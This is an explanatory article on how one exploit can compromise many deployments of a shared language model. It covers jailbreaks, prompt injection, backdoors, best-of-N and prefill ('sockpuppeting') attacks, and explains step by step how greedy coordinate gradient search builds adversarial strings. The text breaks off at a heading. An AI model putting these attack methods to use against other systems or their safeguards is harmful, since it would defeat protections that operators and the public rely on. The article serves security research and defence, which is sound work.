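# Single exploits that compromise every deployment of a shared AI model

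## What does it mean for one exploit to compromise every deployment of a model?

Suppose 10,000 companies run customer-support agents on the same AI model. Each agent has its own name, instructions and access to company systems, but the same model writes all their replies. Then someone finds an input that exploits a flaw in the model. Because the agents share that model, the input may work on all 10,000.

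Computer security researchers have long worried that a single exploit can compromise a whole network of machines running identical software. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) call the AI version of this problem a "vulnerability monoculture" in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the idea to the whole economy. A small number of models, most of them from the United States and China, underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education that together reach billions of people, so a single weakness could do damage in several sectors at once. How close anyone has come to causing such damage depends on what "compromise every deployment" means, and the phrase covers several different claims.

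### One set of weights, many products

A trained language model is stored as a file of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights determine how the model turns the text it receives into a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During training, a developer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts well. After release, the weights normally stay fixed, so conversations don't change them. The model computes each reply anew from the weights and the text it has received.

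A developer can serve every customer with one set of weights by loading copies onto many servers. A company that wants a support agent sends requests to those servers over the internet. Each request contains the company's own instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message, and any documents or search results the agent has fetched. A furniture shop's agent and a bank's agent can run on the same server within the same second. Each is a deployment, meaning one product, service or agent that runs the model with its own instructions, tools and settings. Some developers also publish their weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own machines.

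A company may want weights that suit its business better. Training a capable model from scratch is expensive, so the company takes an existing one, the base model, and trains it further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps its past support chats. The result is called a fine-tune. A fleet is all the deployments that run the same model or models built from the same base.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that a flaw in a widely used model can affect a wide range of applications built on it. They add that each application brings its own vulnerabilities, such as private data that the company has let the agent access. So two deployments with identical weights can still differ considerably in how easy they are to compromise and in what an attacker gains.

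Deployments of the same model can also differ in their safeguards against misuse, which include safety training, filters on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring. Safety training is part of the weights and is copied with them, while filters and monitoring are separate from the weights. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a notice from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes two products built on one underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is for a small number of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity. Someone who gets a request past Fable 5's filters has defeated one part of that product, but has not necessarily learned anything about the weights.

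### Jailbreaks, adversarial strings, prompt injections and backdoors

Imagine a model whose developer has trained it never to give away the ending of a detective novel.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, if a model is supposed to keep the murderer's name in a mystery novel secret, a reader who gets the name by presenting the question as an exercise for librarians has jailbroken the model.

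An adversarial string is text, often meaningless to people, that a search procedure has found to change a model's behaviour. In this example, a program might try thousands of small changes to a row of word fragments, keep each change that makes the model more likely to answer, and end with a line of gibberish that gets the model to reveal the name when the reader pastes it after the question. That string would also be a jailbreak, though many other jailbreaks are ordinary prose that somebody wrote by hand.

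In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them against its owner's wishes. David C's 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate, without access to the recruiter's system, hides text in his CV instructing the model to approve him for interview.

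A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose someone who supplies training examples adds a few hundred in which the answer to any question containing the word "marmalade" gives the full ending of the novel. The finished model then reveals the ending only when a question contains that word. Vassilev and colleagues note that such a trigger can act as a general jailbreak, and they cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and further safety training.

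Willison (2024), a software developer and popular blogger, complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The standards institute's taxonomy only partly clears up the confusion, because it also includes "direct" prompt injection, in which the user overrides the application's instructions. For questions about fleets, it is better to reserve the term for indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker and the user are different people.

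### Four meanings of "universal"

Most often, "universal" means that one method works for any harmful request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that keeps producing accurate, harmful information over the many exchanges a real harmful project takes, whereas a one-off jailbreak yields a single toxic sentence.

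In older research, a universal attack is strictly one that succeeds on all possible inputs. Companies use a looser definition. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* counts a jailbreak as universal if it unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, so a method could qualify without unblocking answers to questions about biology. The difference matters because developers do not defend all subjects equally. Davies reports that, on one model, his team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories.

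Published success rates also need careful reading, because an attack success rate can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of test requests on which the attack works at least once. If each attempt independently has a one-in-ten chance of working, a user who tries each request fifty times will succeed on about 99.5% of requests. A paper could accurately report this attack's success rate as 10% or as nearly 100%, depending on the definition.

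A "universal" exploit can also mean one that works across all the deployments of one model. This is the sense that matters to the 10,000 companies, and it has no settled name. Shared weights help the attacker, since identical weights compute identical probabilities from identical text. But each deployment puts a different system prompt before the attacker's words, and some deployments also use a different filter. A jailbreak that relies on a careless phrase in the furniture shop's system prompt will fail at the bank, whose prompt doesn't contain that phrase.

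An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was built on. Transfer matters most for closed models, whose weights an attacker cannot inspect. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes an attacker who runs a search on an open-weight model and then uses the resulting input on a larger, proprietary one.

Last, an attack may work across models fine-tuned from the same base, which are related but not identical. The marmalade backdoor could work this way, because it may survive in every model that companies build from the poisoned base. It would not transfer to an unrelated developer's model, which never contained the backdoor.

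An attack can have one of these properties without the others. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) showed this on more than 40 open models that take both images and text. The researchers adjusted an image step by step until it made a model likely to give harmful and useful answers to a set of harmful prompts. This always succeeded on the model under attack within 500 steps, and the image worked for many different requests. It had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision or language component with the model attacked. They then built single images against eight models at once, and each image worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

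The image partly worked on close relatives of the attacked model, which had started from identical weights and differed only in some extra training data. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the answers were. The image raised the relatives' score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. The effect was smaller after more training: when the attacked model had gone through its training data three times instead of once, it scored about 40% with the image and about 30% without it. An image like this would presumably work in every product that ran the attacked model unfiltered, but in very few others.

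The poor transfer was at least partly a fault of the method. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports images that work across both requests and models. The researchers constrain the image so that its pattern does not fit one model too closely, and they reward answers for their meaning, where earlier work had required set wording. Their result supersedes the 2024 result as a general conclusion about image attacks. The 2024 attack still shows that an exploit can be universal across requests without working across models, because it did the first and transferred poorly to other models.

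An attack string may also break several models but work for only one harmful request. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues count such strings in their measure of "systemic adversarial robustness". For each request, they look for the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a given share of a pool of models, then divide that number by the size of the pool. For a pool of eight language models from five developers, their search needed 5.4 strings per request, on average, to break all eight. After they trained every model in the pool on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, it needed 4.1, and after further training on outputs of Claude Opus 4.6 it needed 3.8. For a smaller pool of five Qwen models and one Llama, the average fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7 after the same two rounds of training.

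These estimates are upper bounds, because a better search might find a smaller set. If one string always compromised every model in a pool, that pool would score 1. None of these pools did, though the smaller one came fairly close because its models shared a teacher. How broadly an exploit works across models also seems to be a matter of degree, which the word "universal" somewhat obscures.

### Misusing a model and hijacking someone else's agent

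A man with a jailbreak for the support model can open the chat window of any of the 10,000 companies and get the agent to produce whatever the safeguards were holding back. Doing the same at a second company gains him little. The second agent runs on the same weights and has the same knowledge to give. (A fresh account may help him dodge a ban or a usage limit.)

The attacker does not gain control of other people's agents, because his text goes only into his own conversation. The model computes the next customer's reply from that customer's text, which includes nothing he typed. So a jailbreak can be universal in all four senses without the 10,000 companies' other customers ever noticing.

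The distinction is less clear when an agent has powers that its user lacks. Vassilev and colleagues write that an attacker who talks to an agent directly may aim to misuse its tools or run database commands on the company's systems. If a support agent can issue refunds or look up any customer's order, the attacker may be able to steal from the company or read its files, so the number of companies he can attack matters. He still has to attack each one separately, and what he gains depends on what each has connected to its agent.

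To hijack an agent working for someone else, an attacker must put text into the agent's input or plant a behaviour in its weights. Vassilev and colleagues describe these as separate capabilities. A jailbreaker needs only query access, the ability to send the model messages. A prompt injection requires "resource control", the ability to change a web page, document or email that the agent will read. A backdoor requires control of some of the training data or the model itself. The categories can overlap. For instance, if an agent stores what one customer wrote and reads it back while serving another, the stored text is a prompt injection, whatever the first customer intended.

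Prompt injection works because a language model has no separate channel for instructions. David C explains that the model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, including both the owner's instructions and a stranger's CV, and he doubts that anyone will fully fix this. He says the possible damage is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He therefore passes on the rule that an agent processing a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. If two companies use the same model and receive the same malicious email, the one that follows this rule may lose nothing, while the other may lose its customer records.

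### Three conditions for a fleet-wide compromise

For one exploit to compromise a whole fleet, the deployments must share the weakness, the attack must reach them, and it must do its harm before anyone repairs the fault. Because all three conditions must hold, their rates multiply. To return to the 10,000 support agents with invented numbers, if 80% would obey a certain planted message, 5% of those read the page where the attacker put it, and half of these act on it before the model's developer blocks it, the attacker compromises 200 agents, or 2% of the fleet. Studies of jailbreaks and transfer mostly measure the first rate, the share of deployments that have the weakness.

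The difficulty of delivering an exploit to many deployments depends on whether they share inputs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers organisations that run several agents together and rely on them to catch one another's mistakes. The paper warns that if all the agents run on one base model, a single adversarial prompt can mislead them all at once, and their agreement will then look like confirmation. In such a system, the owner delivers the prompt for the attacker by giving every agent the same input. An attacker targeting 10,000 unconnected companies has no such shared input to use, and must find a page that many agents read or send a great many emails.

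How an exploit gets fixed depends on who holds the model's weights. When Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and put it in front of the model for all users. No supplier can do this for a company that runs a downloaded open-weight model, so the company has to learn of the weakness and then add a filter, or retrain or replace its copy.

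## Why does an exploit found on one copy work on the others?

The furniture shop's copy and the bank's copy have the same weights, so they compute the same probabilities from the same text. An input that makes a forbidden answer likely on one copy makes it equally likely on the other. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, generated 100 replies twice on each of two small open-weight models, always taking the most probable token. The second set matched the first token for token.

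Copies match slightly less closely on a busy commercial server. The server processes requests in batches whose size varies with the load, and a different batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes how it rounds the sum. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab who consider this the main reason that identical requests get different replies even without deliberate randomness. According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), the researchers sent a large Qwen model 1,000 identical requests and got 80 different replies, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. A model usually refuses in its first few words, so differences that late will rarely turn a refusal into an answer.

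If a jailbreak works on a furniture shop's deployment of a model but fails on a bank's, the cause is probably a difference between the two deployments. Deployments of the same model can differ in how they randomly pick tokens, and in their system instructions, tools, reasoning settings, model version, weight precision and filters.

### Random sampling and repeated attempts

Most deployments draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up (at zero, never). The same jailbreak can therefore fail on an agent and then work on it a minute later. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), researchers scored ten replies to each jailbreak prompt. Most prompts got the same score every time, but nearly one in five received both the lowest and the highest possible harm scores.

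Suppose a jailbreak works on 5% of attempts. An attacker who tries it once on each of the 10,000 companies' agents will succeed about 500 times. Someone who only wants the forbidden answer needs just one agent and can keep trying it. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 - (1 - p)^k, which is about 92% for p = 0.05 and k = 50.

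*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024) describes an attack that relies on repeated attempts. A program takes a harmful request, scrambles some letters, changes capitals at random, adds typing errors, sends the result and checks the reply. If the model refuses, the program tries a new variation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of 159 harmful requests when asked once in plain text. It answered 41% when the program tried 100 variations of each request, and 78% with 10,000 variations. GPT-4o answered 89% with 10,000 variations. Varying the text worked much better than repeating it. On the strongest model from each of three developers, 500 variations got answers to at least 3.5 times as many requests as 500 repeats of the plain text.

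The researchers then sent each successful prompt 100 more times. At temperature 1, the prompts worked only about 30% of the time on average, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature zero, each prompt either nearly always worked or nearly always failed. An attacker who sent one successful prompt to many identical agents could therefore expect to compromise a fraction of them at temperature 1, and nearly all or nearly none at temperature zero.

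The formula can overestimate success because it assumes that p is the same for every request. If a jailbreak works 10% of the time on half of all requests and never on the other half, the average is still 5%, but 50 attempts per request will break only about 50% of requests, not the 92% the formula gives. Hughes and colleagues found that success rose slowly in this way, roughly following a power law. This let them predict the result of 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000 with an average error of under five percentage points.

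Later work has tried to explain the curve. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that each request has its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). Under this assumption, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^(-α), where a small α means that many requests are nearly impossible to break. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that a fixed exponent fits and proposes a model in which the exponent grows slowly with N, so a very persistent attacker does better than the power law predicts. Biroli fitted this model to tests on small open-weight models, with 100 variations of each request and 300 replies to each variation. The fitted model then predicted the results of a separate attack with 10,000 variations.

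Repeated attempts may also not be independent. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests against Gemma-2-9B, with two different defences. One, called SAGE, tells the model to judge the request before answering. It stopped 99.8% of attempts, but the attacker succeeded at least once on 12 of the 100 requests. The other, a separate classifier, stopped only 95.6% of attempts, but the attacker succeeded on just 10 requests. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded on nearly all 100. A separate classifier gives the same verdict whenever it reads the same text, so repeating an attempt helps the attacker little. With SAGE, the model makes a new random judgement each time it replies.

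### System prompts, tools, versions and filters

Ordinary system prompts can change an attack's success rate by 50 percentage points or more. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, built jailbreaks against seven open-weight models in their default state, then retested them on the same models with a system prompt describing a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted. One attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% of test requests to 58%. A different attack's rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2%. The researchers also tested 15 role prompts that people had shared online, using an attack that originally succeeded on 14% of requests. A philosophy tutor prompt raised that rate by 50 percentage points, and a performance engineer prompt lowered it by 10.

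An exploit found on the bare model may work better on a company's customised agent, or hardly at all. But the system prompt mattered much less where the attack was very strong. The attack whose success rate went from 2% to 58% on Llama-2-7B succeeded on 94% to 98% of requests on Vicuna-7B, whichever personality the researchers put in the system prompt. A company can't rely on its own instructions to protect it from an exploit that strong.

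There is less evidence on the effect of tools. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) tested prompt injections against agents that all ran on one model, Qwen-Flash, in four simulated settings. One type of injection succeeded in 40% of cases in an office workspace, 58% in banking, 77% in travel booking and 90% in the messaging service Slack. The agents' tasks differed as well as their tools, so the tools alone may not explain the different success rates.

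Many models can also write out their reasoning before they reply, and a company can often turn this on or off. Turning it on raised the injection's success rate in three of those four settings, including banking, where it rose from 58% to 80%. Reasoning also made jailbreaks more effective in other tests of Qwen models. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B replied safely to 75.6% of jailbreak attempts without reasoning and 52.0% with it. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), the increase in harmful answers was smaller, between 3 and 11 points for three sizes of Qwen3. More reasoning isn't always worse. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports an attack on GPT-5-mini that worked best at low reasoning effort and less well at minimal and high effort.

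Companies don't all upgrade on the same day, so several versions of a model may be in use at once. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the same 1,500 jailbreaks on successive versions. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous domain. Of the expert-assembled jailbreaks, ten were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with little change, but does not measure how often.

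Newer versions are usually harder to jailbreak, according to *JailMeter* (2026), which covers 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, but there are exceptions. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used two automated methods on three Claude models and succeeded in 5.76% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on the newer Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the rise. Both methods write new prompts, so these figures measure how easily an attacker can find a new exploit, not whether an older one still works.

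A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines often compresses it by rounding each weight. In a 4-bit copy, each weight takes one of sixteen values. Kaya sent 400 jailbreak prompts to Llama-3.2-3B, and the original complied with 45.0% of them while the 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. Of these prompts, 54 worked only on the original and 13 only on the compressed copy. In a test that supplied the first words of a compliant reply, 4-bit compression raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful continuations from 18.0% to 24.2%. With milder 8-bit compression, the overall rates stayed about the same, but the outcome still changed on 3% to 10% of prompts.

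Filters outside the model may matter most, since they can stop an attack that works on the model itself. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested jailbreaks against a full pipeline with input and output filters, and at least one filter could detect nearly every technique. Success rates from tests on a bare model therefore overstate the danger to companies that use a good filter. They may understate it for a company that buys access through an unofficial reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared such resellers with the official services. Under one attack, a service sold as GPT-5-mini had a harmfulness score of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for the real one.

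### Sockpuppeting: the same model, open and closed

A program that talks to a model over the internet usually sends the whole conversation with each request, labeling each message as the user's or the model's. Some services also let the program write the start of the model's next reply, a feature called prefill. Developers use it to make a model answer in a particular format, but an attacker can use it to add a few words of agreement after a harmful request. The model often continues the reply and complies, because safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, which the attacker has already written.

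The January 2026 version of *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) was the first to call this simple attack sockpuppeting, though the revised paper reserves the name for a more elaborate version. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tried three short openings on each of 100 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any of the three worked. They broke 22% of requests on Gemma-7B, 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B. Gemma often began to comply and then went back to refusing. The exact wording also mattered. On Qwen, the standard opening broke 61% of requests, while a slightly altered one broke 98%.

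In April 2026 Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, tried 14 versions of the attack on models from several services. The rates below are shares of 420 attempts on each model, so they can't be compared with the paper's rates, where an attacker gets three chances at each request.

| Model | Where it ran | Prefill accepted? | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google Vertex AI | Yes | 15.7% |
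| Claude 4 Sonnet | Google Vertex AI | Yes | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Own server | Yes | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Own server | Yes | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft Azure | Yes | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Own server | Yes | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Microsoft Azure | Yes | 0.5% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | Google Vertex AI | No | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AWS Bedrock | No | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWS Bedrock | No | 0% |

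Do gives no success rate for the same requests without prefill, so the lowest figures are hard to interpret. The zeros are easier to explain. The attack succeeded on 90% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B when Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran the model themselves, but Amazon's Bedrock service rejected all 420 of Do's attempts before they reached the model. GPT-4o was also open to the attack through Microsoft's service, while OpenAI's own service does not accept prefill. In both cases the weakness was in the weights, and the provider determined whether an attacker could exploit it.

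Anthropic has since removed prefill from its Claude 4.6 models. Companies that host a model themselves have to block prefill, because popular server programs such as Ollama and vLLM accept it by default.

### How many deployments fall together

Suppose 10,000 companies each deploy an agent, and a new exploit has a 10% chance of working on any given one. On average, it will work on 1,000 agents. That average could come from exploits that each work on about 1,000 agents, or from one exploit in ten that works on all 10,000 while the rest work on none.

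The difference lies in how strongly the deployments' weaknesses are correlated. Let q be the chance that one deployment is vulnerable, N the number of deployments, and r the correlation between any two of them, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Each deployment contributes a variance of q(1 - q), and each of the N(N - 1) ordered pairs contributes r times as much. Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the share of the fleet that is vulnerable:

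q(1 - q)[r + (1 - r)/N]

With q = 0.1 and N = 10,000, the expected loss is 10% of the fleet at both r = 0 and r = 1, but the standard deviation rises from 0.3 percentage points at r = 0 to 30 percentage points at r = 1.

Even a small correlation of r = 0.01 raises the standard deviation to 3 points, ten times what it would be for unrelated deployments. Adding more customers barely lowers it, because the term (1 - r)/N is already close to zero and r does not depend on N. Lowering r requires deployments that fail for different reasons, which is the usual argument for mixing models from several vendors.

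The studies above allow a rough guess at r. Kaya's counts for Llama-3.2-3B imply a correlation of about 0.67 between the original and its 4-bit copy across the 400 jailbreak prompts. If every pair in the fleet were that similar, the standard deviation would be about 25 points, close to the maximum. In Park and colleagues' most extreme case, where a personality prompt raised an attack's success rate from 2% to 58%, the correlation between the two deployments was at most about 0.12. Even if every pair had a correlation of 0.12, the fleet's standard deviation would be about 10 points, more than thirty times the figure for unrelated deployments.

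## How is one adversarial string found, and when does it work on other models?

Mixing models from several vendors protects a company only if an exploit built for one vendor's model fails on the others. Much of what researchers know about whether exploits transfer between models comes from adversarial strings, because a program can generate thousands of them using one model and test them on another.

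The idea came from image recognition. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues made an image classifier mislabel images by changing them too slightly for people to notice. Many of the altered images also fooled classifiers that had been trained separately. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) then showed that adding one faint pattern to almost any photograph could make a classifier mislabel it, and that the same pattern worked well across different networks. In 2019 Eric Wallace and colleagues did something similar with text. Their program, as described in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020), started from a neutral phrase and kept replacing its words until the phrase, placed before or after any input, pushed the model towards an answer the attacker chose. Phrases built on the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, also worked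 on a version three times the size.

### Greedy coordinate gradient search

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of search to chat models that refuse harmful requests. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), looks for a short string that an attacker can paste after a request.

The program needs a way to score each string. Zou and colleagues scored a string by how likely it makes the model to begin with an opening that agrees and restates the request. If the request is for the name of the murderer in a detective novel, the target might be "Certainly, the murderer in this novel is". This is easier to hit than one particular harmful answer, which would fit only one request and would be just one of many that serve the attacker equally well. As with sockpuppeting, a model that starts this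 way usually goes on to answer, but here the string has to get the model to write the opening itself. Without the restatement, a string such as "forget the question and tell a joke" could score well.

Let s be the string, x_j the j-th request and y_j its target opening. Let p_m(y_j | x_j, s) be the probability that model m produces this opening after reading the request and the string. GCG tries to make the following sum, the loss, as small as possible:

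L(s) = −Σ_m Σ_j log p_m(y_j | x_j, s)

The probability of an opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an opening has ten tokens and the model gives each a 90% chance, the opening has a probability of about 35% and adds 1.05 to the loss. An opening the model is certain to write adds nothing. Because the loss sums over several requests and several models, a string scores well only if it works on most of them.

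Zou and colleagues used strings of 20 tokens, and Vicuna, one of the open-weight models they attacked, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^90 possible strings, too many to try. Even changing one token at a time leaves about 640,000 possible swaps. The program therefore uses the model's gradient to guess which swaps would lower the loss. It treats the token at position i as a list of 32,000 numbers, all zero except for a one at the current token. The gradient g_i estimates how the loss would change if each number rose a little. Swapping token a for token b changes a's number from one to zero and b's from zero to one, so the predicted change in the loss is g_i(b) − g_i(a). Since g_i(a) is the same for every b, the most promising replacements are the tokens with the most negative gradient.

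This prediction is rough, because replacing a whole token is not a small change. The program uses it only to draw up a shortlist, and then tests candidates properly. Each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at all 20 positions, summed over the requests and models.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient, which gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Choose 512 of these swaps at random and compute the actual loss of each resulting string.
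4. Keep the string with the lowest loss and go back to the beginning.

After 500 steps the program has tested 256,000 strings. Zou and colleagues found that the program did better when it started with one request and added each new request only after the string worked on all the previous ones. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so an attacker can run GCG only on models he can download.

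GCG differs only slightly from an earlier method, AutoPrompt, which picks one position at each step and tests swaps only there. Zou and colleagues used each method to build one string on 25 harmful requests, then tried it on 100 new ones. The difference mattered a lot on Llama-2-7B, where AutoPrompt's string worked on 35% of the new requests and GCG's on 84%. On Vicuna-7B, which is much easier to break, both worked on 98%. So one GCG string could be universal across requests, at least on the model it was built on.

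The strings aren't pure gibberish. Zou and colleagues found a readable instruction in one about how to begin the reply, although the search had started from meaningless filler and didn't reward good English. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) offers a possible explanation from experiments on GPT-2. The model's internal representations of the strings were close to those of the offensive text they had been built to elicit, so it may process such a string much as it would a meaningful sentence.

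### From Vicuna to ChatGPT

Zou and colleagues had no access to the weights of ChatGPT or Claude, so they built strings on open-weight models and sent them to the closed ones. They built two strings on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, and a third on those two models plus two versions of Guanaco. The table shows the share of 388 new harmful requests that each closed model made a reasonable attempt to fulfill.

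| Added after the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of two strings built on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One string built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three strings joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the four strings above | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

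The bottom row made the paper famous, but there the attacker could try four different exploits on each request, and on PaLM 2 he also got eight replies to each attempt. The results for a single string are weaker. The string built on Vicuna and Guanaco worked on 1.8% of requests to Claude 2, so it broke all five models on at most 1.8% of requests. It broke the other four on at most 29.1%. This was still a remarkable result in 2023, when few people expected a string built on a small downloadable model to work on GPT-4 at all.

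Adding more text or searching for longer sometimes lowered the success rate. Joining three strings raised it a great deal on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to understand the message and replied with a request for clarification. As the program searched using the Vicuna and Guanaco models, success on the closed models rose for roughly the first half of the 500 steps and then began to fall, even though the loss did not get worse. By then the string was probably fitting peculiarities of the four source models that the closed models did not share.

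Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was an easy target because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes it a partial copy of GPT-3.5. Image researchers already knew that attacks transfer well between a model and its copies. Zou and colleagues suggested making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether attacks on those models would improve. Claude's chat website also seemed to filter messages before the model read them, which may have further lowered the attack's success rate against Claude.

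These rates are historical. The researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing, and expected their example strings to stop working.

### Failures to transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tried the attack on a wider range of targets. They built three strings on each of the combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco that Zou's team had used, and tested them on 13 open models. They measured how much each string increased the share of requests that a model answered harmfully. The strings produced no increase on average on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Starling-7B-beta, but some worked on MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B.

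The resistant models had all gone through preference training, in which people or another model compare replies and the developer trains the model towards the preferred ones. Meade and colleagues next built strings directly on such models, but the strings often failed even on the models they were built on. Three strings built on Llama-2-13B raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points on the requests used in the search. Strings built on Llama-2-7B did not work on Llama-2-13B, or vice versa, although the two models belong to the same family.

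Models trained to refuse only by imitating examples were much easier to attack than their refusal rates suggested. The training data for one, Saferpaca, included a few hundred examples of safe replies. Without an adversarial string, it gave harmful answers to only about 2% of unsafe requests across five sets of tests, close to Llama-2's 0%, but GCG found strings that worked on it within the first few steps. Meade and colleagues also trained a model to imitate Llama-2's replies. It copied Llama-2's refusals almost perfectly but gained little of its resistance to GCG.

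The findings of Meade and colleagues only partly refute the 2023 results. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5. They saw little transfer to GPT-4, but they note that OpenAI, which had received a warning about the attack by then, might have patched the model without saying so. The two teams also measured success differently. Zou's team reported the better of two Vicuna strings, while Meade's averaged three. Meade's team had a separate model judge whether each reply was harmful, while Zou's mostly checked for stock phrases of refusal. Under that looser test, a reply that rambles without refusing counts as a success.

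The newer study refutes the belief that a string built on one model will reliably work on others. It does not claim that no strings transfer, and the journal version has a milder title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025).

GCG still gives very uneven results across models, even without transfer. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against transferred strings, reports running the search directly on two open models, with a separate string for each of 100 requests. The search succeeded on 77% of requests to Mistral and 5% of requests to Llama-3-8B, a difference the paper attributes to Meta's preference training. In tests for *SALSA* (2026), GCG succeeded on only 21% of requests to Vicuna-7B, the model on which Zou's team had reported 98%. That gap probably reflects differences in set-up and judging as much as the attack itself.

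Images transferred even less well. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose images broke the attacked model and almost no others, think the search had too many possible images to choose from. A 20-token string can take at most about 10^100 values, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, can take nearly 10^2,000,000. With so many options, a program can always find a pattern that exploits the attacked model's quirks, without finding a weakness that other models share. This would explain why, in the same experiments, breaking eight models with one image took about as many steps as breaking one. It also fits Cui and colleagues' finding that constrained images transferred better.

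Schaeffer and colleagues did get images to transfer well when they built each one on eight close relatives of the target model. These images worked on the target nearly as well as on the models they were built on. But an attacker rarely has eight close relatives of someone else's closed model, and some small differences between models were enough to stop the attack. Even images built on eight models failed on one relative that had started from the same weights but had gone through an extra training stage, which adjusted only the part connecting its image and language components.

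### What predicts transfer

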